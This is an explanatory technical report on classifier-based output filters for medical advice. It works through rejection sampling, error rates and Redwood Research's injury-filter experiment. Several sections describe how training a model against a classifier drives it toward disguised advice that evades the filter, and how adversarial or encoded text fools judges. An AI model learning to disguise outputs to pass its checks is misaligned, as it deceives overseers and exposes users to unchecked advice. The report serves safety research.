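Only the second factor, the chance that the filter accepts at least one draw, depends on N, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is an upper limit on the product, however many samples are drawn. With three draws, the filter rejects all of them 0.4% of the time for a prompt with a base rate of 2%, and 36% of the time for a prompt with a base rate of 80%. When that happens, the system still needs a canned reply.

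Raising the ceiling requires a better classifier, or a second one that misses different cases. If two classifiers each missed 15% of advice, and did so independently, 2.25% would get past both. But classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on another mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that nine leading judges together amount to about two independent votes.

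### Many narrow classifiers side by side

A developer concerned about medical advice probably has other concerns too. According to Cheng and colleagues, IBM runs its health detector alongside detectors for personal information, hateful or profane language, inappropriate content such as pornography, and text that may be under copyright. A harmless response has to pass all of these detectors.

If classifier i has a false positive rate fᵢ and the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless responses that at least one of k classifiers flags is

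F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)

Ten classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless responses together flag 9.6% of them, and fifty flag 39%. Cheng and colleagues don't give error rates for the other four detectors in their suite. If those four matched the health detector's rate on production texts, 2.86%, the five together would flag 13% of harmless responses. At its rate on HeAL, they would flag 54%. These combined rates assume that the classifiers' errors are independent.

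The classifiers' mistakes may not be independent here either, but in this case correlation helps, because it lowers the total share of responses that at least one classifier wrongly flags. That total ranges from the highest single rate, if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, to the sum of the rates, if no two classifiers wrongly flag the same response. Classifiers for medical, legal and financial advice may well overlap, since all three could wrongly flag the same bossy phrasing.

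Each classifier's false-alarm limit is roughly the total rate the developer can tolerate divided by the number of classifiers. The filters in *SGM* covered 17 rules. For them to flag only 1% of harmless responses in total, each rule could account for only about 0.06%, or six in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of labelled examples, and reaching it means raising the classifiers' thresholds, which makes them miss more of the responses they are meant to catch.

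Rejection sampling makes users wait longer. With five independent detectors at the HeAL rate, it would take 2.2 draws on average to get an accepted response, and with ten it would take 4.7, even if the main model never did anything wrong.

### How filtering and training can have the same target

Filtering changes how likely each response is to reach the user. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the main model writes response y, and a(y) the probability that the filter accepts it. For an ordinary filter with a threshold, a(y) is 0 or 1. A soft filter instead draws lots. If the classifier gives a response a 30% probability of being advice, the soft filter accepts it 70% of the time. In both cases the accepted responses follow the distribution

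P_filter(y) = P₀(y) × a(y) / A

where A is again the average acceptance probability. Statisticians call this conditioning on acceptance. With a threshold, all accepted responses keep their relative probabilities. If the main model was twice as likely to give one harmless answer as another, it still is. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that no other method has this property.

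Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can aim at exactly the same distribution. Take the logarithm of the acceptance probability as the reward, and let β be the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution P that maximises

J(P) = Σ P(y) log a(y) − β Σ P(y) log(P(y)/P₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the original model, KL(P‖P₀). When β is 1, the two sums combine into a single sum of P(y) log(P₀(y)a(y)/P(y)). Replacing P₀(y)a(y) with A × P_filter(y) gives

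J(P) = log A − KL(P‖P_filter)

Training can't change log A, which depends only on the original model and the classifier. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is P = P_filter. The first attempts of a perfectly trained model would have the same distribution as the outputs that the soft filter lets through.

This is a special case of a result that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss for any reward and any β. They treat the original model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence, and training approximates the updated belief. Filtering reaches the same kind of target by sampling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the general case. For a log-acceptance reward the optimum is

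P*(y) ∝ P₀(y) × a(y)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the strength of the update, with a strong penalty giving a modest one. At β = 0.1 the acceptance probability is raised to the tenth power, as if each response had to win ten separate draws of the soft filter's lottery.

In practice, the penalty β can be much smaller than 1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used this form of the optimum, set β to 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarising tasks. Those values aren't directly comparable with a β of 1 here, because the reward in that paper came from human preferences and was on a different scale.

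Training also may not reach the optimum it shares with filtering. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the calculated optimum, though longer training largely closed it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that a model that generates one token at a time can't, in general, match a strictly filtered distribution through fine-tuning alone. The paper proposes training the model close to the target and using rejection sampling to correct the remaining difference. Strict filters are also difficult to use as rewards. A rejected response has an acceptance probability of 0, so its reward, the logarithm of that probability, is minus infinity.

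### Why optimisation finds the misses

An invented example shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose the main model gives three kinds of response to a question about back pain. Most contain no advice, and the classifier accepts them with probability 0.90. A few contain plain advice, and it accepts those with probability 0.05. One in a thousand contains disguised advice, such as "people in your position usually find that two tablets every six hours does the trick". The classifier accepts these with probability 0.99 because they resemble general information.

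| | No advice | Plain advice | Disguised advice | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 88.4% |
| β = 1 (same as the soft filter) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.0% |
| β = 0.02 | 89.3% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 91.0% |
| β = 0.01 | 6.6% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

At first, weakening the penalty eliminates plain advice, as the developer wants. After that, the model can gain reward only by shifting from responses that score 0.90 to responses that score 0.99, which the classifier has misjudged. A developer who tracked only the last column would see steady improvement.

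Training favours disguised advice here because it scores higher than honest information. If some responses without advice scored higher still, training with a weak penalty would favour those instead, and they might not be good responses. For example, the answer to a question about back pain that an advice classifier scores highest may be one that doesn't mention backs. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty the optimum is to produce only the highest-scoring response or responses, and that this ruins a language model even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

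Giving every accepted response a reward of 1 and every rejected one 0 would remove the advantage of a response scored 0.99 over one scored 0.90. The optimal model then multiplies the original probability of every accepted response by the same factor. As the penalty for departing from the original model weakens, the optimum approaches the original model with an ordinary threshold filter, so in theory this training is no worse than filtering. But a model that gives only disguised advice earns the same reward as one that gives no advice, so if the penalty is weak, little stops training from drifting from one to the other.

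Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this drift happens in an idealised training process with no penalty. Let q be the share of accepted responses that the classifier should have rejected. It grows whenever

L + qD > 0

D measures the difference between the weight changes that would make wrongly accepted responses more likely and those that would make correct responses more likely. It is never negative, so the term qD always pushes q up, and it pushes harder as q grows. L can be positive or negative. It is positive if the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones.

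In the simulations, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%. For the detector at a base rate of 2%, q starts at only 0.36%, so L matters most at the beginning. L could well be positive for medical advice. Training a model to sound general and impersonal moves it away from plain advice, but also towards advice that sounds general and impersonal.

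Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record, because the prompts, responses and rewards would be the same whether or not some accepted responses were wrong. For the same reason, no penalty based only on the model and the classifier can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses without losing correct ones. A guarantee requires outside information, such as people checking a sample of accepted responses. The analysis assumes that the classifier never rejects a correct response, which isn't true of a detector that wrongly flags 14%, but the point about the record holds anyway because responses that the classifier doesn't distinguish get the same reward.

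The detector's error rates alone aren't enough to predict how bad the drift will be. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors tied to some feature of the response. Random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which for this detector is 1 − 0.15 − 0.143, or about 0.71, so the main model would learn more slowly but in the right direction. However, a trained classifier makes the same mistake each time it gets the same text, and if a certain phrasing reliably gets past it, the main model can learn to use that phrasing. The survey concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how common the error is.

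Filtering an untrained model creates much less of this pressure. Since a(y) is at most 1, filtering multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1/A. For the detector at a base rate of 2%, that is 1.19, so advice that the detector misses becomes at most 19% more common. In the table, training at β = 0.01 makes disguised advice 934 times as common as in the original model. The filter only selects from what the main model already writes, and doesn't train it to use wordings that the detector misses.

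Stopping at the first acceptable response protects the filter. A system that draws many responses and shows the highest-scoring one is optimising again. In the back pain example, it would show disguised advice whenever at least one draw contained it, which happens 1% of the time with 10 draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the same argument about testing whole models. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a well-behaved model, and a test correctly classifies 90% of well-behaved models and 90% of badly behaved ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries a new idea until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being well behaved. If the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the chance may stay at 10%, if training easily turns bad models that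 fail into bad models that pass. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence, which works much better if they can't look up the translation beforehand.

The 10% is a worst case that depends on the test being easy to get around. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of good behaviour, so developers must choose which to train on and which to hold back. The measures they hold back determine how well they can check the result. For medical advice, this is a reason to train with one classifier and keep another, built from different data, for testing.

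### Hardness results for external filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably detect harmful prompts or outputs.

The proofs construct models that hide harmful content in innocent-looking text, and for output filters they also assume that the harm is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. Medical advice is much closer to that case, because a patient has to understand a recommendation to use it, and a classifier can read the same words. The results therefore don't show how low a classifier's error rates can go on ordinary responses from a model that isn't hiding anything. They are more relevant if a user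 asks for the dose in a cipher, because the advice can't then be read directly from the response.

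## Why some properties are easier to classify than others

Suppose the main model writes, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours." A developer could ask a classifier five questions about this response, and some can't be answered from the response alone.

| Question | Answer | What a classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention a drug? | Yes | The response and a list of drug names |
| Does it give advice? | Yes, under IBM's definition | The response and a definition of advice |
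| Is the advice individualised? | Depends on what the user asked | The conversation and a definition |
| Is it correct? | Depends on the condition and the setting | The conversation and medical knowledge |
| Is it safe for this user? | Unknown | Medical knowledge and facts about the user |

The advice is individualised if the user described a bad back and asked what to take, but not if they asked what the leaflet says. It is harder to judge whether the dose is correct, because four doses add up to 1,600 mg a day, which is above the 1,200 mg limit on American non-prescription packets but within the range doctors prescribe.

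Ibuprofen can also be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer or failing kidneys. If the user never mentioned the condition, no classifier can find it in the text, so the only accurate answer is "can't tell".

Several differences between these questions could make a property easier or harder to classify:

- whether people who read the same text give it the same label
- whether the evidence is in the response, in the rest of the conversation or out in the world
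- whether the classifier has to notice something present or something missing
- whether the property is a topic, a kind of statement or a matter of truth
- how many texts fall close to the boundary
- whether anyone gains by disguising the property

Researchers have rarely varied these factors one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that apply one method to several properties, and those properties usually differ in more than one factor.

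### How far people agree

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark that scores chatbots' health answers against criteria that physicians wrote. It includes physicians' verdicts on whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

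Agreement rates are similar for other medical judgements. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and found that pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts. Three medical students rated conversations from AMIE, g-AMIE's predecessor, for individualised advice and agreed 80% of the time.

Raw agreement can be misleading because people who guess will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51. In HealthBench, 77% of the verdicts were "met", so two physicians who guessed at random in that proportion would agree on 65% of cases. That puts HealthBench's kappa at only about 0.36, although its raw agreement is slightly higher than in the Japanese version.

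Disagreement also limits how well a classifier can appear to do. Suppose each response has a right label, and each rater gives that label with probability a, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If any two of the medical students agreed 80% of the time, each student was right about 89% of the time, and a classifier that was always right would match one student's labels only that often. The same calculation gives 87% for HealthBench and 86% for the Japanese version. A classifier that scored higher would have learned the rater's habits in addition to the property.

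Using several raters raises this limit. The majority label of three such students would be right about 96% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues instead based their reference labels on the two students who agreed on over 90% of turns, which implies that each was right about 95% of the time or more. Gemini's accuracy of 95.96% is therefore roughly the highest that such labels can measure, and a better classifier might not score higher.

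HealthBench's automatic grader seems to be near this limit too. It is usually scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 when its answers were compared with physicians' answers, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, reports 0.707 after repeating the comparison on 3,000 responses. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when compared with one another, depending on the theme, so a newer model could know far more medicine than GPT-4.1 and still not score much higher.

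Physicians disagreed somewhat more on some criteria than on others. The disagreement rate was lowest for criteria about hedging, at 19.2%, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for whether the response sought the context it needed. Borgohain and Mariathas stress how little the criterion matters, since it accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, but this statistic understates the effect. If physicians disagreed on 19% of cases in one half of a dataset and 30% in the other, the difference would account for less than 2% of the variation, even though disagreement was over 50% more common in the second half.

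People can also agree on a broad verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, had nine people judge whether 40 chatbot responses were unsafe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.88 for the overall verdict, but 0.54 for whether the response treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help with that behaviour. These two judgements had three possible ratings instead of two, which may explain part of the drop. A developer who splits a broad safety policy into narrow classifiers should check agreement on each part, because high agreement on the whole doesn't guarantee it.

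### Facts that aren't in the text

HealthBench also offers a way to separate missing information from unsettled medicine. In a separate exercise, physicians tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these tags with the disagreement over responses:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
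| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about a response roughly twice as often when the user had left something out or written unclearly. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. Physicians can agree that a response handles a question well even if nobody knows the answer.

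Across all three groups, the disagreement rate was about 19%. If missing and unclear information caused all of the difference between the groups, fixing every such prompt would cut the rate by roughly a third, to about 13%. The rest of the disagreement must have other causes, such as loosely worded criteria, different standards or slips. The physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so consistently strict or lenient physicians are not the main cause.

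When a classifier does have the patient's details, some safety questions are fairly easy to classify. *MedGuardBench* (2026) covers 17 kinds of risk to an individual patient and compares 12 models under three training methods. Ordinary training on labelled examples was mostly enough when one clear fact in the text determined the answer, such as pregnancy, alcohol use or a second drug that interacts with the first.

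Risks that depend on a threshold, such as whether a dose is safe for someone with weak kidneys, were harder to classify because the classifier has to compare a measurement with a cut-off. Performance on these categories improved most with a method that checks each kind of risk separately. Allergies and interactions with food take several steps of reasoning from the patient's profile to the drug. Performance on these improved most with reinforcement learning, although this made models built as safety filters block too much. Caffeine and tobacco remained difficult because the dataset contained few examples of them.

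Other facts appear in neither the response nor the conversation because they are about the world, and some of them differ between countries. Hisada and colleagues had to replace foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119, and American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. They then graded the same responses under the adapted criteria and under a plain translation of the originals. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading without changing the criteria. A classifier for correct advice that learned from American labels would therefore misjudge some responses in Japan. A classifier for whether a response gives advice at all should be much less affected, because what counts as a recommendation doesn't depend on the country.

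### Topics, advice and truth

Topics and tasks are relatively easy to recognise. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to restrict models to one kind of request, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and have them refuse everything else. One approach used a probe, in this case a small neural network that classified each request as permitted or not from the main model's activations. Probes performed consistently well, even when the training data contained few kinds of request to refuse, though they sometimes refused permitted requests.

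Telling advice from information on the same topic is harder than recognising the topic, as IBM's labelling exercise shows. Most of the errors in its health labels were health texts without explicit advice that had been mislabelled as "advice". Cheng and colleagues found no errors when they checked a small sample of texts on general subjects, which they had labelled by the same procedure.

Developers have often avoided classifying whether statements are true. Meta left election misinformation and defamation out of its safety classifier Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, because judging them requires up-to-date facts and a way to check them. The later Llama Guard 4 includes both, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, but adding a category doesn't give a classifier access to newer facts.

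The MLCommons safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), includes defamation, defined as a verifiably false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, however, raters are told to check only whether a response contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice appears to be true. This makes the label much easier to assign, but a response recommending a lethal dose passes if it has a disclaimer, and one recommending a sensible dose fails if it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test for inaccurate medical advice.

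Apart from the timing, disclaimers are easy to detect because they tend to look alike. AILuminate accepts a disclaimer anywhere in the response, so a classifier can't establish that one is missing until the response ends. A filter that scores tokens as they appear would have to hold back any dose the response gives until then, or risk blocking an acceptable response.

It is harder to detect that a response should have asked about ulcers, because the classifier has to work out what a good response would have contained before it can tell what this one lacks. Physicians in HealthBench often disagreed about context-seeking, which fits this explanation. But they disagreed least about hedging, which can also be missing from a response, so the numbers only weakly support the idea that omissions are harder to classify in general.

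### Specialised advice in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks include medical advice under "specialised advice", but the category has no fixed meaning. If the ibuprofen response also told the user to check with a pharmacist first, it would still violate Llama Guard 2's definition, which covers any specialised medical advice. AILuminate would accept it because of the disclaimer. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers harmful advice, so anyone applying it would have to know whether the dose was harmful.

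Meta published Llama Guard 2's error rates by category. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared five classifiers on a similar set of categories. Two were different sizes of Llama Guard 3, and the other three were smaller models trained on labels from the larger Llama Guard 3.

| Category | Llama Guard 2, miss rate | Llama Guard 2, false positive rate | Five classifiers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime (physical harm) | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.61–0.78 |
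| Privacy (sensitive information) | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.37–0.42 |
| Non-violent crime (illicit acts) | 8.2% | 0.9% | 0.30–0.38 |
| Hate (hate and defamation) | 19.0% | 0.5% | 0.46–0.63 |
| Specialised advice (harmful advice) | 19.2% | 0.9% | 0.29–0.42 |
| Sexual content | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.63–0.76 |
| Self-harm | 27.7% | 0.2% | 0.54–0.68 |

Violence was relatively easy to classify in both sets of results, but the two sets conflict on much else. Privacy and non-violent crime were among the best categories for Llama Guard 2 and among the worst for the five classifiers, while self-harm was among the worst for Llama Guard 2 and among the best for the five classifiers. Advice was in the middle of the range for Llama Guard 2 and near the bottom for the others.

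Much of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers tested the classifiers. Meta scored responses and counted any unsafe flag as a catch, even if the classifier named the wrong category. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues scored users' prompts and required the right category. The categories don't match exactly either. For example, "physical harm" also includes weapons, which Meta lists separately. Llama Guard 2 missed 26.3% of the weapons cases.

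Rarity explains some of the low F1 for advice. The test set contained 76 advice prompts and 200 physical-harm prompts out of 1,176, and F1 tends to be lower for rarer categories because precision is lower. A classifier with 75% recall and a 4% false positive rate would score 0.77 on a category with 200 prompts and 0.64 on one with 76. That leaves most of the gap unexplained. Rarity also can't explain why all five classifiers did much better on self-harm than on illicit acts, since each category had 100 prompts.

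Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the errors to the category definitions, because small and large classifiers failed in the same places. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since three of the five classifiers had learned to copy one of the others and would have copied its mistakes.

The choice of text to classify may matter more. The advice prompts came from AILuminate, which defines specialised advice by what the response contains. But the classifier had to label the user's question, which contains neither the advice nor the disclaimer. This is less of a problem for violence, because the harm is often clear from the request.

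Another Meta experiment gives clearer evidence that definitions matter. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.736 on BeaverTails, a public dataset that treats more responses as unsafe than the model's own policy does. Further training on examples from that dataset raised its F1 to 0.852, but also raised its false positive rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. The model and the test stayed the same, so much of the original shortfall came from applying a different definition rather than from an inability to read the responses.

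### Close calls and disguise

Llama Guard 2 had its highest false positive rates on specialised advice and non-violent crime, at 0.9% each. This is unsurprising for advice, because so much harmless text resembles it. In IBM's production texts, health text without advice outnumbered advice by about 44 to 1. A property that less harmless text resembles would produce fewer borderline cases, even if its definition were no clearer.

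The data for advice classifiers doesn't always cover these borderline cases well. Detecting-Health-Advice, one of IBM's two public datasets, has separate labels for weak and strong advice, but Cheng and colleagues counted both as advice, so their classifier couldn't learn the difference. For g-AMIE, the students could rate a turn as "unclear", but the 11 examples in Gemini's prompt came only from turns rated as advice or not advice.

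Experts are also less reliable near a boundary. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous. When pathologists saw the same atypia slide twice, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. This is good evidence that borderline cases are inherently harder, because the experts and the task were the same.

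Disguised content is harder to classify. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which tests attempts to get round a model's safeguards, the automated judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Some of the false alarms occurred because the judges were tuned to keep misses low. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreak attempts are harder for both people and automated judges to assess, particularly when the responses are encoded or told as a story.

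Maple and colleagues left specialised advice out of this test. AILuminate allows such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, which someone trying to get round safeguards will simply ignore. A policy that bans the advice itself might give some users a reason to disguise their requests. But most people seeking medical advice want a plain answer, so ordinary users rarely try to evade a medical-advice filter. Training the main model against the classifier could create a much stronger incentive to evade it, because disguised advice would earn a reward.

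### What a stronger model can fix

Vocabulary is often enough to identify a text's subject, but telling harmful text from harmless text that resembles it requires some understanding of the sentence, and stronger classifiers do this better. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters. Its average F1 across the categories was 0.529, close to the 0.556 of Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. But on 600 harmless prompts, chosen to include many that look harmful, the word counter wrongly flagged 25.2%, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% and a language model with only half a billion parameters flagged 3.8%.

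Stronger models also reduce the problem of missing medical knowledge, particularly if they can search, because most of that knowledge is already written down. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' chats. After setting aside 150 that weren't clinical, it found support in an authoritative guideline for 881 of the other 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and described the evidence as lacking or disputed for 9. For the remaining 67, the guideline had nothing relevant. A language model did much of the checking, and the paper lowers its estimate to 86% to allow for checking errors.

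In the Japanese project, GPT-5.5 searched the web and drafted changes to the criteria, with citations. Specialist physicians adopted its version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion had come from, flagged problems in 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites. These results suggest that local medical knowledge is no longer a major obstacle for a model that can look things up. They don't show that GPT-5.5 was better than the specialists, who probably rewrote the hardest criteria.

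A vague definition is a different problem from missing information. A stronger model may apply the definition more consistently, but it has no way to determine whether the developer meant to include a bare diagnosis or a poster about drinking fluids. Developers can distinguish the two problems by giving raters the missing facts and asking them to label the examples again. If the raters now agree, they lacked information. If they agree on the facts but still choose different labels, the definition needs another rule or more examples near the boundary.

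A classifier can judge whether a response gives medical advice from the text alone, so most of the remaining difficulty is probably in defining "advice". When it is hard to judge whether the advice is correct, the classifier more often lacks medical knowledge, which better models and access to guidelines can supply. Whether the advice is safe for a particular user may depend on information missing from the conversation, such as a stomach ulcer that would make ibuprofen dangerous. Improving the classifier won't provide that information, but the main model can ask the user before recommending the drug.

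## Experiments with the classifier as an output filter

In theory, an output filter can make a property much rarer if the classifier misses few cases and the main model can write something acceptable instead. Redwood Research tested this in 2021 and 2022, using stories rather than medical advice.

### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave the main model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. The filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and a small classifier can learn to.

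Redwood Research's labelling rule covered any sentence whose most natural reading was that a living person or animal suffered a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death counted as injuries, but damage to skeletons and robots did not. Buck Shlegeris recounts in *Redwood Research's current project* that labellers therefore had to ask whether vampires and the Terminator counted as living.

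More than 100 people labelled the data, though 25 supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as an injury. Injuries are rare in fan fiction, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those that included the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but not bread. This gave them 166,210 training examples, 10% of which contained injuries.

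Redwood collected 100,033 examples for the test set without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each example and a third settled disagreements, which gave 2,447 examples (2.4%) with injuries. Injury was an unusually clear property to label. The first two labellers disagreed on only 391 examples, which implies a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.92, compared with about 0.36 for physicians judging HealthBench responses.

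### A very low threshold

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that would leave the stories about as good as before. They had people compare pairs of completions and used the results to estimate how much each threshold would reduce quality. They chose thresholds of around 0.2%, so the classifier rejected a sentence if it estimated the chance of an injury at more than about 1 in 500.

At these thresholds, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. During rejection sampling, it rejected 50 to 60% of the main model's proposals. This rate is higher because prompts with more rejections need more draws and so make up more of the total. A scene with a sword fight may need dozens of draws, for example, whereas a quiet conversation usually needs only one.

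To check quality directly, Ziegler and colleagues had raters compare a filtered completion with an unfiltered one for each of 5,000 prompts. Raters preferred the unfiltered version about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

This average includes the prompts, about three quarters of the total, where the unfiltered sentence would have passed the filter anyway. For those prompts, the two sentences are effectively two draws from the same distribution, so neither has an advantage. The whole loss therefore comes from the remaining quarter, where raters must have preferred the unfiltered sentence about 52% of the time, which is still a small loss for such a strict filter.

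However, Shlegeris had pointed out at the start of the project that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. A quality test on random excerpts therefore mostly measures whether the filter spoils quiet scenes, and provides little evidence about its effect on fight scenes.

Stories also make filtering easier, because almost any scene can continue in many ways. If a user asks how much ibuprofen to take, there are far fewer useful responses that contain no advice, and a filter that rejected a quarter of harmless responses could make the system much less useful. Ziegler and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether strict thresholds would reduce quality as little in other kinds of open-ended writing.

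### From 2.4% to 0.003%

The first classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. The researchers estimated that, after rejection sampling, 0.003% of completions would still contain an injury, about 1/800 of the rate before filtering. Applying the formula for accepted responses to the test counts gives 0.0028%. The published estimate is slightly higher because it allows for differences between prompts.

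One of the two misses was a clear mistake, a line that mentioned a character who had died. The other was a remark about someone's "past life", which the researchers considered only technically an injury.

The team then trained the classifier on examples that people had written to fool it, a method called adversarial training. Before this training, testers using software tools took 13 minutes on average to find a failure, and afterwards they took 26. The estimated failure rate on ordinary stories went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

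In May 2022 Redwood Research presented these results as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI systems substantially less likely. By September it had concluded that its first account was too positive. It had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and the project "fell well short of that target". After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough for the passage to get through. The team also suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the testers' style.

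That verdict is about the classifier's robustness to people trying to fool it. On ordinary stories, the first classifier still achieved the 800-fold reduction without any adversarial training.

### Using the error-finder as part of the classifier

Early in the project, Shlegeris noticed a problem with looking for the classifier's mistakes and called it "no free lunch". If a developer has a method for finding responses that the classifier has probably misjudged, they could also run it at deployment and pass its result to the classifier, which would then make fewer of those mistakes.

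A developer might look for responses that a second classifier flags and the first accepts, have people label them, and train the first classifier on those labels. But if the second classifier detects cases that the first misses, the developer could simply run both.

Another method is to count the drafts the filter has already rejected. If it has rejected 99 drafts for a prompt and accepts the hundredth, the hundredth is suspicious. In the earlier health-advice example, one prompt in forty leads to advice 80% of the time. With the error rates of IBM's detector, a draft accepted on the first try contains advice 0.36% of the time, compared with 21% for one accepted after three rejections. A filter could therefore lower its threshold after each rejection, or give up after fewer drafts.

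Shlegeris allowed one exception, for labelling responses that the classifier only just accepts. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a response scored as 99.1% likely to be safe is nine times as likely to be a mistake as one scored at 99.9%. These scores help people choose what to label, but they give the classifier no new information because it produced them.

The argument applies to methods that can run automatically on every response. A careful human reader may also find mistakes, but can't read all the traffic. Running several classifiers on every response may be too expensive, in which case a developer can use them to produce labels and train a single classifier to imitate the group. Shlegeris thought the core of the problem was probably solved by then.

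Ziegler and colleagues tried to automate the search for injuries that a classifier had missed. They trained a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but often the passage was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it. The passages also lacked variety. The researchers didn't pursue this approach far enough to collect rigorous data.

### Why Redwood didn't train the generator

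Redwood looked into the second step of its plan, training the main model with the classifier as the reward, and dropped it.

The May 2022 report explains that the filter already provided the safety, so training the main model would mainly save the compute used on rejected drafts. Making the main model as reliable as the filtered system would have required new reinforcement learning methods. Redwood Research thought there was an easier way to save the compute. A developer could use ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9% of first drafts were acceptable, then build the classifier into the main model as a small extra part, so that each check would need almost no extra compute. Only one draft in a thousand would need replacing, so filtering would increase compute use by about 0.1%.

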